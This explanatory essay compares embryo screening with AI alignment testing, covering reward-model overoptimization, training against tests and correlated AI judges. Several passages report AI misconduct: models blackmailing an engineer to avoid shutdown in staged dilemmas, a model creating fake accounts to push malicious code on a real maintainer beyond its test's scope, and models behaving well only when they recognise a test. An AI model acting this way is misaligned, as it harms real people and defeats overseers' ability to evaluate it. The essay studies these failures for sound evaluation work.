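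Nobody has yet followed selected embryos to adulthood, and *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling. The models are fairly convincing evidence that selection can shift the average, because the same arithmetic worked in the 28 families. A couple already having IVF might reasonably want a modest expected gain at a low price. But there is much weaker evidence that selecting on a particular company's score produces the advertised gain in IQ points.

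### The best of many model versions

Ten checkpoints saved from one training run are something like ten siblings. They share most of their history, so they may differ very little. Suppose their true alignment scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the test has an error of 3 points. The highest scorer will appear to be 4.9 points above average, but only about half a point of that will be real. Ten models from different training methods would probably vary more, so choosing among them with the same test could gain more.

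The same problem arises when developers choose which score to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some large companies could privately test many variants there and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would be too high by about two standard deviations of the error.

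LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that testing helps developers find the variant people like best and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more models. It also objected to simulations that treated the variants as equally good, which it compared to treating basketball's best shooter as an average player who got lucky.

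Both sides have a point, and which is closer to right depends on how much the variants differ. If their true ratings vary as much as the measurement error does, half of the winner's lead is luck. New votes on the released model would gradually remove the luck, provided that the leaderboard stopped counting the votes used to select it. Readers could also correct for the luck themselves if they knew how many variants the company had tried, but they can't do so from a single published rating.

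### The best of many answers

Developers can also select among a model's answers. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The model doesn't change, so this is still pure selection.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to copy its preferences, then used the copies to pick answers. As n grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell, a result they called overoptimization. They fitted the curve

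true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The constant α measures how much selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce the gain as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and that form then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

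The falling curve means that the highest-scoring answers include many that the reward model overrates for some particular reason. The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall, because if the errors were normal and independent of true quality, the shrinkage formula would apply. A higher score would then still mean a better answer on average, though the improvement would be smaller than the difference in scores. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

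Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data matters. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model as the judge, and used them to choose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. For each reward model, they recorded the best true score it could reach with any number of answers to choose from. This score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by only 40% when the data increase 500-fold.

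This complicates the advice to improve the test before adding candidates. A better reward model is worth having, but more data improves it very slowly, much as more embryos slowly improve the best of the batch. In the theory behind the experiment, whichever runs out first limits the gain, the data or the strength of selection. A developer who compares many more answers without collecting more preferences will eventually select mostly for mistakes. (For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well as its square root, so the exact law is uncertain. Nor have Aouad and colleagues tested it with human judges.)

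### When a top score is probably a mistake

Selection can erase its own gains. Suppose an answer's true quality and the scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Suppose also that a bug gives full marks to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. If the batch contains any of these answers, one of them is selected, and on average it is no better than an answer picked at random.

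| Answers compared | Chance that a buggy answer wins | Average true gain | Gain without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | practically 0 | 2.72 |

A developer who checked only small batches would hardly notice the bug. The scores themselves would look better and better as the batches grew.

Heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect without any single bug. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. When the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a very high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under some further conditions, the average quality of candidates above a cut-off falls back to the average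 of all candidates as the cut-off rises, so in the limit selection achieves nothing. (The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The paper also proves that if the errors have sufficiently light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising average quality without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online post about the same mathematics, advises against selecting too hard in the first case and recommends selecting as hard as possible in the second.

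The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to belong to the second case. The models scored tens of thousands of texts, and most of the score distributions were close to normal, though one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. The researchers also searched for text that one of the models would overrate, and found only modestly high scores. Heavy tails are a serious possibility for future scoring systems, but these two models have shown little sign of them so far.

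Light tails aren't enough, however, if the size of the errors depends on quality. Suppose a scorer judges outstanding answers perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on ordinary ones. Above a high enough score, nearly all the answers will be ordinary ones that the scorer overrated, because outstanding answers good enough to earn that score are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate the assumption that errors are independent of quality. That may be why the true score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though heavy-tailed errors seem uncommon in reward models.

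## Candidates that adapt to the test

Choosing the highest scorer, even from many candidates, does not change any of them. A laboratory can count an embryo's chromosomes without changing them, but an AI model can change because of its tests. Developers can use a test score as a training signal or revise their methods after a bad result, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. This is the most serious limit of the comparison with embryo screening, because error rates that researchers measured on one set of models may not hold for models that have adapted to the test.

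### Two uses for the same test

In MacDermott's example, one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, and the alignment test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. MacDermott also supposes that a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would produce a model that passes but is still misaligned.

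If the developer uses the test only to accept or reject finished models, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows what training against the test could change:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio, the fraction in brackets, is 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1.

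Now suppose the developer trains against the test. Training makes many small changes to the model's weights, each meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails the alignment test. The easiest way to remove a misaligned model's penalty is a tiny change that lets it pass, whereas making it aligned might take a much larger change. Nearly every model then passes, aligned or not, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

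The 50% follows strictly from the assumptions, but the 10% is an estimate. MacDermott considers it likely but says nobody can be sure how a penalty will change the course of training.

In an example from the post, Alice and Bob each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French, and both will judge by whether a person can translate one particular sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it. Bob puts up a poster showing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation and collects the money. Alice probably finds a French speaker, but Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

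MacDermott argued that a developer who detects misalignment can discard the model and try another idea, rather than having to either stop developing AI or train the fault away. But this works only if some of the available ideas are good and the test is reasonably accurate. In MacDermott's more pessimistic example, 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. Training against such a poor test might leave that chance at 1%, so neither policy would give much reason to trust the model.

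### When training on a test can pay

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the arithmetic but objects to the conclusion that developers should always keep a good test out of training. The odds formula holds for any method of training, provided that both of its inputs describe models trained by that method. Training on a test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned in the first place. The result depends on which effect is larger, as these invented figures show:

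| How the developer uses the test | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, which makes some models aligned and weakens the test | 30% | 4 | 63% |
| Training, which makes most models aligned and ruins the test | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, a pass gives no information about whether a model is aligned, but the developer still does better than it would by screening, because most of the models are aligned.

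Training on the test is worthwhile if it multiplies the odds of alignment by more than it divides the likelihood ratio. The more accurate the test was, the more the odds must improve to make up for losing it. If the ratio falls from 9 to 1, the odds must rise more than ninefold, so the share of aligned models must rise from 10% to more than 50%. With the poor test, the ratio can only fall from 2 to 1, and raising the share from 1% to a little over 2% would be enough.

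According to the reply, training on a test could produce aligned models mainly because the pressure to pass may shape a model's aims early in training, when it may be too weak to pass by pretending. Those aims could then persist after the model becomes able to fake the result. The reply compares this with upbringing, where a test of good values that works on children often fails on adults.

Its example uses a very crude test, asking the model whether it is aligned. A developer could ask this while the model is weak, keep only the versions that answer yes, and then train them on lessons that are easier for honest models than for dishonest ones. By the end of training the question would be useless, since any capable model could answer yes. But more of the models might be aligned than if the developer had asked only at the end.

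This thought experiment assumes that a model's aims form early and then stay fixed. If a model already has other aims when the developer starts penalising failures, training may teach it to hide those aims. A badly chosen test can even be worse than no test. Suppose a developer rewards models for admitting to very few mistakes. An honest, mostly aligned model with some small faults would find that hard, while a dishonest model could never admit to anything. The test might then pass a larger share of misaligned models than of aligned ones.

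The reply also questions how much follows from the tiny change in MacDermott's example. Suppose the change reduces the loss by 1 unit because the model now passes the test, but raises it by 10 because the model gets worse at its other tasks. Training would then be unlikely to make the change. Knowing that a misaligned model could easily pass the test is therefore not enough to predict that training will make it pass.

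In MacDermott's example, only 18% of finished models pass, so a developer who can afford three full training runs has a 45% chance that at least one will pass. Training on the test would make nearly every run pass, which would give the developer a model to release but no reason to trust it based on the test.

The reply suggests that a good test is better used on small trial runs of each idea, to learn which ideas tend to fail and then use the full budget for the most promising one. A developer with several tests could also train on one and keep another for screening. If training on the first raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 25%, and the second still had a likelihood ratio of 9, a model that passed the second would have a 75% chance of being aligned. This works only if the tests are different enough that learning to pass one doesn't teach a model to pass the other.

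### Fitting the test one failure at a time

When a model fails the test, most developers try to work out what went wrong, change the data or the rewards, and train again. Their methods gradually come to suit the test, even though the training loss includes no penalty for failing it.

MacDermott concedes this, and compares it to how machine-learning researchers use a validation set, a collection of examples they keep out of training and use to compare methods. Researchers do sometimes overfit to it, ending up with a method that does well on those examples in particular. In practice this is a much milder problem than overfitting to the training examples.

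One reason is that a bare pass or fail carries very little information. Ten such results have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, whereas training against the test can use its score to adjust billions of weights thousands of times. But a developer usually sees far more than whether the model passed. A developer who reads the failed conversations and writes new training examples to match them gives the next model a good deal of information about the test.

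As a rough illustration, take 100 of MacDermott's training methods. Eighteen produce a passing model at once, and 9 of those models are aligned. Suppose the developer keeps revising each of the other 82 methods until its model passes. One of the 82 models was already aligned and had failed by mistake. Assume that the revisions cure the misalignment in only a quarter of the other 81, and in the rest just change how the model behaves in situations like the test. About 20 then become aligned, and 61 pass while still misaligned. All 100 methods now produce passing models, of which about 30 are aligned. That is better than the 10% expected from training directly against the test, but well below the 50% from discarding failures.

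A model could also learn how to pass a test from its training data, even if its developer never meant to include the test. Developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include descriptions of well-known alignment tests and discussions of the right way to respond.

### Training on test-like cases at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a developer trains a model on something close to its own test. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They chose models whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario was published, so that training could not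 have included descriptions of it.

They measured misbehaviour as the average over three staged situations, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the rate was 22%. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
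| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on even thousands of examples of a model doing the right thing in nearly the same situation had only a small effect. To get better examples, the researchers told the model writing them to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, among other things. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers explained the ethics of the situation more fully, and training on them worked much better.

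But the improvement was largely confined to the test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit that looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour, and training on the similar dilemmas did not lower the rate of misbehaviour in that audit. In the odds formula, the training had made a pass weaker evidence of alignment without much increasing the share of aligned models. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

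The advice data did better, achieving the same score with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on it also did best of those compared on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The advice conversations look quite unlike the tests, in which the model itself has to act. In the conversations, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only helps to think it through.

The researchers also trained models on other broad material: documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about AIs acting well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of training with rewards.

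But unfamiliar material isn't enough by itself. The advice conversations went through several drafts, and in the last step Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

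The results partly support both MacDermott and the reply. Training on something close to the test spoiled it as a guide to wider behaviour, and a different kind of training improved the model. The experiments in the table didn't test either side's prediction exactly, because they taught models from good examples instead of penalising failures. The researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts with rewards.

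Kutasov and colleagues also compared many versions of their data on the same three tests, so they were gradually fitting their methods to those tests. Some of the winning version's lead could be luck, as with any top score. The separate audit is a partial safeguard, but covers a limited set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests would reveal, and they lack systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow.

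### Models that recognise a test

A misaligned model can pass a test it has never trained on if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends. Even if only a modest share of misaligned models do this, screening becomes much less effective. Suppose that in MacDermott's example some of the misaligned models recognise the test and always pass, while the rest still pass 10% of the time.

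| Misaligned models that recognise the test | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 15% |
| 90% | 91% | 10% |

If only one misaligned model in ten recognises the test, nearly twice as many misaligned models pass as when none recognise it. If nine in ten recognise it, the developer learns nothing from a pass, and screening does no better than training against the test.

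An incident at UK AISI shows how hard real results can be to interpret when models can recognise tests. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations.

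In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection and tested several models in it. The newest Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did much better than its predecessors, and the researchers had no examples of it attacking to analyse. But Opus 5.5 also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and models that write this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour.

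An AI model can score better on a safety test than an older one simply by recognising the test more often. Suppose the old model attacks in 36 of 100 runs and the new one in 8. The old model recognises the test in 10 runs and the new one in 80, and neither attacks in those runs. In the remaining runs, the old model attacks in 36 of 90 and the new one in 8 of 20. Both rates are 40%, so the new model would be no safer in real use, although its score is more than four times better.

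Comparing only the runs without recognition, as in this example, is a sensible first step, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The runs it doesn't recognise are also not a random sample, since they are probably the most realistic ones and may differ in how tempting the attack was. The new model might really have improved, but we can't tell how much from the number of tests it recognised.

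Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. When Mythos 5 attacked, it often wrote that its target was simulated, and its reasons were frequently bad. For example, it commonly concluded that a software project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

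The incident is a strong reason for developers not to dismiss misconduct in a test on the grounds that the model had identified the situation as harmless, because Mythos 5 produced the same excuse when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour in a recognised test deserves much less weight.

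A developer also can't solve the problem by asking the model what it would do. In the recreated incident, the researchers gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, it increasingly answered that an attack would do harm, but even with 16 such additions it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in all but 3 of 25 runs. A test made up of questions would have passed six of the seven models in this comparison, which often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people.

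A test may eventually become unusable. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In earlier tests, AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute warned that its results should be read cautiously because models were becoming more aware of evaluations and the tests covered few kinds of misconduct.

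### How embryos came to exaggerate

An embryo in a clinic can't respond to a chromosome count, but McCoy and Haig argue in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020) that embryos have adapted to a much older test. They propose that a mother's body unconsciously screens embryos for quality early in pregnancy, and that embryos evolved to exaggerate the signals it relies on. At least 22% of human embryos, and possibly more than 70%, die in the first month after conception.

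The test depends on hormones. After an ovary releases an egg, the tissue left behind, called the corpus luteum, produces progesterone, which maintains the lining of the womb. The corpus luteum needs luteinising hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland, and the amount it needs rises rapidly. About two weeks after ovulation, the mother's LH is no longer enough, so progesterone falls and she sheds the lining along with any embryo in it. An embryo can prevent this by releasing chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which acts on the corpus luteum in the same way as LH. An embryo needs well-functioning cells to produce a lot of CG, so the amount it produces is a rough guide to its health.

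An embryo's genes can raise its CG level without making it any healthier. Suppose the corpus luteum needs 100 units to survive, healthy embryos produce about 120, and unhealthy ones about 80. If a mutation doubles an embryo's output, an unhealthy embryo with the mutation produces 160 units, more than a healthy one without it. The mutation spreads because it helps embryos survive, and the test becomes a worse guide to health as it spreads. Once every embryo has it, healthy embryos produce 240 units and unhealthy ones 160, so all of them pass.

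Mothers whose bodies require more of the hormone now have an advantage, because they waste fewer pregnancies on embryos that would fail later. If the requirement rises to 200 units, the test separates healthy embryos from unhealthy ones as well as it originally did, but every embryo must produce twice as much hormone to pass. The next mutation that increases output starts the cycle again. McCoy and Haig call this a proxy treadmill, where a proxy is a measurable stand-in for a quality that is hard to measure directly.

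They point to two changes in CG that look like such shortcuts. The human genome has six copies of a gene for part of the hormone, compared with three in rhesus macaques, and extra copies can increase production. CG also lasts far longer in the blood than LH. Half of a dose of LH disappears in 21 to 25 minutes, whereas estimates for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours. At a constant rate of production, a hormone's level is proportional to how long it lasts, so even the lowest estimate for CG implies a level at least 26 times that of LH.

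The gene copies and half-lives have been measured, but McCoy and Haig inferred the history from them. Keegan and Patten (2022), in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, offer another explanation that doesn't require a test of embryo quality. Their explanation involves two neighbouring genes that children usually inherit together. One version of the pair makes mothers produce less LH and embryos produce more CG. A mother with one copy of that version passes it to half of her embryos. Those embryos can make up for the hormone she lacks, but siblings without that version are more likely to be miscarried, however healthy they are.

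Let t be the share of the siblings without the gene pair that die for this reason, and let s be the proportion by which the mother's total number of children falls. For every surviving child with the pair there are 1 − t without it, so a share 1 ÷ (2 − t) of her children carry it. The pair becomes more common if

(1 − s) ÷ (2 − t) > ½

which simplifies to t > 2s. If half of the siblings without it die, the pair can spread even though mothers who carry it have 20% fewer children. Much of the early loss in human pregnancy might then benefit neither mothers nor their offspring.

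As Keegan and Patten say, both processes could have operated. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether mothers lose more early pregnancies than would be best for their own reproduction, which is very hard to measure. Many embryos that miscarry have abnormal chromosomes, which fits the idea of a quality test. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because many embryos of all kinds have some abnormal cells.

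If McCoy and Haig are right, no one had to intend the exaggeration. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the same thing can happen wherever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, and their examples include embryo selection and the objectives of AI systems. This mainly requires more than one way to produce the result that counts. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for each rat's tail. People could get tails by killing rats, but also by cutting the tails off live rats and breeding more of them. An embryo can have a high CG level because it is healthy or because its hormone lasts longer, and a model can pass an alignment test because it is aligned or because training has taught it what the test rewards.

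Embryos have so far not adapted to the chromosome screen used in fertility clinics. Most aneuploidy arises anew in the egg rather than being inherited, so embryos that pass don't produce descendants that are better at passing, and clinics have been screening for only a few decades.

Training can change a model within a single run, whereas an embryo can't change the genes it inherits. Evolution is more like the slow change in training methods, since developers reuse the methods whose models pass the test. But the test won't necessarily improve as models adapt to it. Mothers whose bodies relied on a worthless signal would have left fewer descendants, while an AI developer may keep using a worthless test until something goes wrong.

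Raising the pass mark may not help the developer either. It made the hormone test work again in the example only because every embryo had the mutation and healthy embryos still produced more of the hormone. If a misaligned model has learned to score 100%, any pass mark that excludes it will also exclude the aligned models. McCoy and Haig's other remedy is to add a different test. If female birds can no longer judge males by the redness of their feathers, they may also come to require a vigorous dance, which is harder to fake. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a test that wasn't used to train the model or choose the training methods, and that the model can't easily tell from ordinary use.

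## Retesting, repair and copying

A second, different test disturbs an embryo far more than it does a model. The clinic usually has to thaw the embryo, remove more cells and freeze it again, whereas a developer can test a copy of the model and leave the original untouched.

### A second biopsy

Clinics seldom repeat a biopsy to check a clear result. They mostly repeat one when the first sample gave no result, which happens in 2% to 6% of chromosome screens, according to the review *Trophectoderm Biopsy*.

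*Impacts of double biopsy and double vitrification on the clinical outcomes* (Bickendorf, Qi and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of embryos that tested euploid and were transferred. Embryos with two biopsies and two freezings were 28% less likely to lead to a birth or continuing pregnancy than embryos with one of each (95% confidence interval 18% to 37%). For embryos with one biopsy but two freezings, the reduction was 21%, so the extra freezing may cause most of the reduction seen with two of each.

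The real harm could be smaller. All the studies used old records, only 407 transfers followed a second biopsy, and an embryo whose first sample failed may already have been weaker. *Embryos With “No Result” After PGT-A* describes several studies that found no harm from a second biopsy, and one in which the live-birth rate was 27.3% after two biopsies and two freezings, compared with 50% after one of each.

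Suppose the full 28% is real. An embryo with no result has a 60% chance of being sound, and a sound embryo has a 60% chance of becoming a baby, so transferring it untested gives a 36% chance of a baby. If the clinic retests it with a test that has 90% specificity and transfers it only if it passes, the chance is 0.36 × 0.9 × 0.72, or 23%. The patient avoids some failed transfers but loses about a third of her chance with that embryo.

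Retesting looks better for an embryo that the clinic would otherwise throw away. Cheng and colleagues found euploid inner cells in 19% of embryos with a segmental result. On the same assumptions, a second biopsy would give such an embryo about a 7% chance of becoming a baby, compared with none if the clinic discarded it. (Transferring it without a second biopsy would give 11%, with more risk of failure or miscarriage.)

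A retest that removed no more cells would avoid this trade-off. One option is to test the fluid around the embryo, as the Australian clinic did, but Yang and colleagues report that agreement with the biopsy ranged from 30% to 86% in different studies. In the study with 30% agreement, the embryo's own DNA typically made up only 8% of the sample, and much of the rest came from the mother. *Genetic analysis of biopsy-related droplets and its potential applications in PGT-SR patients* tests another option, the droplets of fluid left over from the biopsy itself. Among seven embryos whose first biopsy had failed, the droplets gave a reading for six, and all six readings agreed with a second biopsy on whether the embryo was euploid, though seven embryos is a very small sample.

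### When two biopsies disagree

A second biopsy takes different cells, so it can disagree with the first even if the laboratory reads both correctly. Tikhonov, Krapivin and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Examination of PGT-A Detected Genetic Pathology in Compartments of Human Blastocysts*, took second biopsies from 23 embryos that had tested abnormal. Four samples gave no result. Of the other 19, nine agreed fully with the first biopsy, three agreed partly and seven did not agree at all. Sorting their cases by the first result gives a much clearer picture:

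| First result | Second biopsies | Agreed fully | Agreed partly | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal in all the sampled cells | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Mosaic | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

With 19 embryos, the true rate of full agreement could be anywhere from 24% to 71%, so the series doesn't establish that the test fails about half the time. For ethical reasons, the researchers had no euploid embryos for comparison, so the series also can't show how often a pass would change on retesting. The rate of agreement also depends on the mix of results in the sample. Cheng and colleagues found that the inner cells matched the biopsy in 94% of whole-chromosome results but only 25% of segmental ones. At those rates, the same test would show 80% agreement in a sample of 80 whole-chromosome and 20 segmental results, and 39% if the numbers were reversed.

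In another small series, Huniadi, Naghi and colleagues (2026, *Aneuploidy Patterns and Chaotic Embryos in IVF*) retested 19 embryos with five or more chromosome errors each. They say none was euploid, although they list results for only 11.

Two biopsies can also agree and both be wrong. Tikhonov and colleagues took embryos apart and counted selected chromosomes in single cells. One embryo had four copies of every chromosome they counted. Both biopsies had missed this because their methods measured relative amounts of DNA. The first had shown only a partial loss on chromosome 2, and the second had looked normal. In another embryo, both biopsies suggested that every cell had an extra chromosome 12, but nearly half of the cells had the normal two.

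An embryo may also change after its biopsy. Abdelbaki, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Live imaging of late-stage preimplantation human embryos reveals de novo mitotic errors*, filmed 223 cell divisions in 13 donated blastocysts and saw misaligned chromosomes in 8% of the divisions. Most of the cells they could follow were in the outer layer, so there is less evidence about the cells that form the fetus.

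### Several tests on one model

Repeating an alignment test on a model mainly reduces chance errors. Adding a different test can help much more if its errors are different.

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is sound are 1 to 9 before any test, and a sound model is nine times likelier to pass than a defective one. If a developer has three such tests with independent errors, each pass multiplies the odds by nine:

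1:9 → 1:1 → 9:1 → 81:1

A model that passes all three tests has a 99% chance of being sound. But only 0.9³, or 73%, of sound models pass all three. The developer has to reject more models overall, so the average number of training runs per release rises from 5.6 to about 14.

Now suppose some defective models have a fault that none of the tests can detect. Each test still passes 10% of defective models overall, and the tests' other errors are independent of each other.

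| Defective models that all three tests miss because of a shared blind spot | Defective models that pass all three | Chance that a model passing all three is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 88% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% |

In the last row, the second and third tests catch no defective models that the first missed, but they still reject some sound ones, so passing all three is slightly weaker evidence of a sound model than passing one. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. If 5% of defective models pass all of them, even unlimited tests that never rejected a sound model could raise the odds that a passing model is sound only to 20 to 9, a 69% chance. A defective model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could easily be among that 5%.

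Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. They compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. They therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety tests.

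### Judges that make the same mistakes

Direct measurements of how often alignment tests fail together are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI judges, which are language models that score other models' answers. Many alignment tests use such judges, so a mistake the judges share can affect more than one test.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

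effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. (The formula describes how much information their average contains, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.)

The best judges shared even more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges were each wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second judge repeats roughly six in ten of the first one's mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the reference answers, since good judges would all be marked wrong wherever the reference answer was wrong.

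Adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best judges alone, so adding independent judges helps little if they are often wrong.

Other studies also find that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which is worrying if people rely more on AI judges because of that improvement. Using a different type of AI judge may not help,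 since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by another type of AI judge.

Developers could plant faults in models, run several alignment tests on each model, and count how often the tests miss the same fault. They could then train a model against one of the tests and see whether the others also become worse at catching the fault.

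### Sibling embryos and related training runs

Candidates can fail together too. In the trial by Yan and colleagues, laboratories tested three embryos from each of 603 women, and 30.2% of the embryos were not euploid. If the embryos' results were independent, the share of women with no euploid embryo would be

0.302³ ≈ 2.8%

or about 17 women. The actual number was 17.

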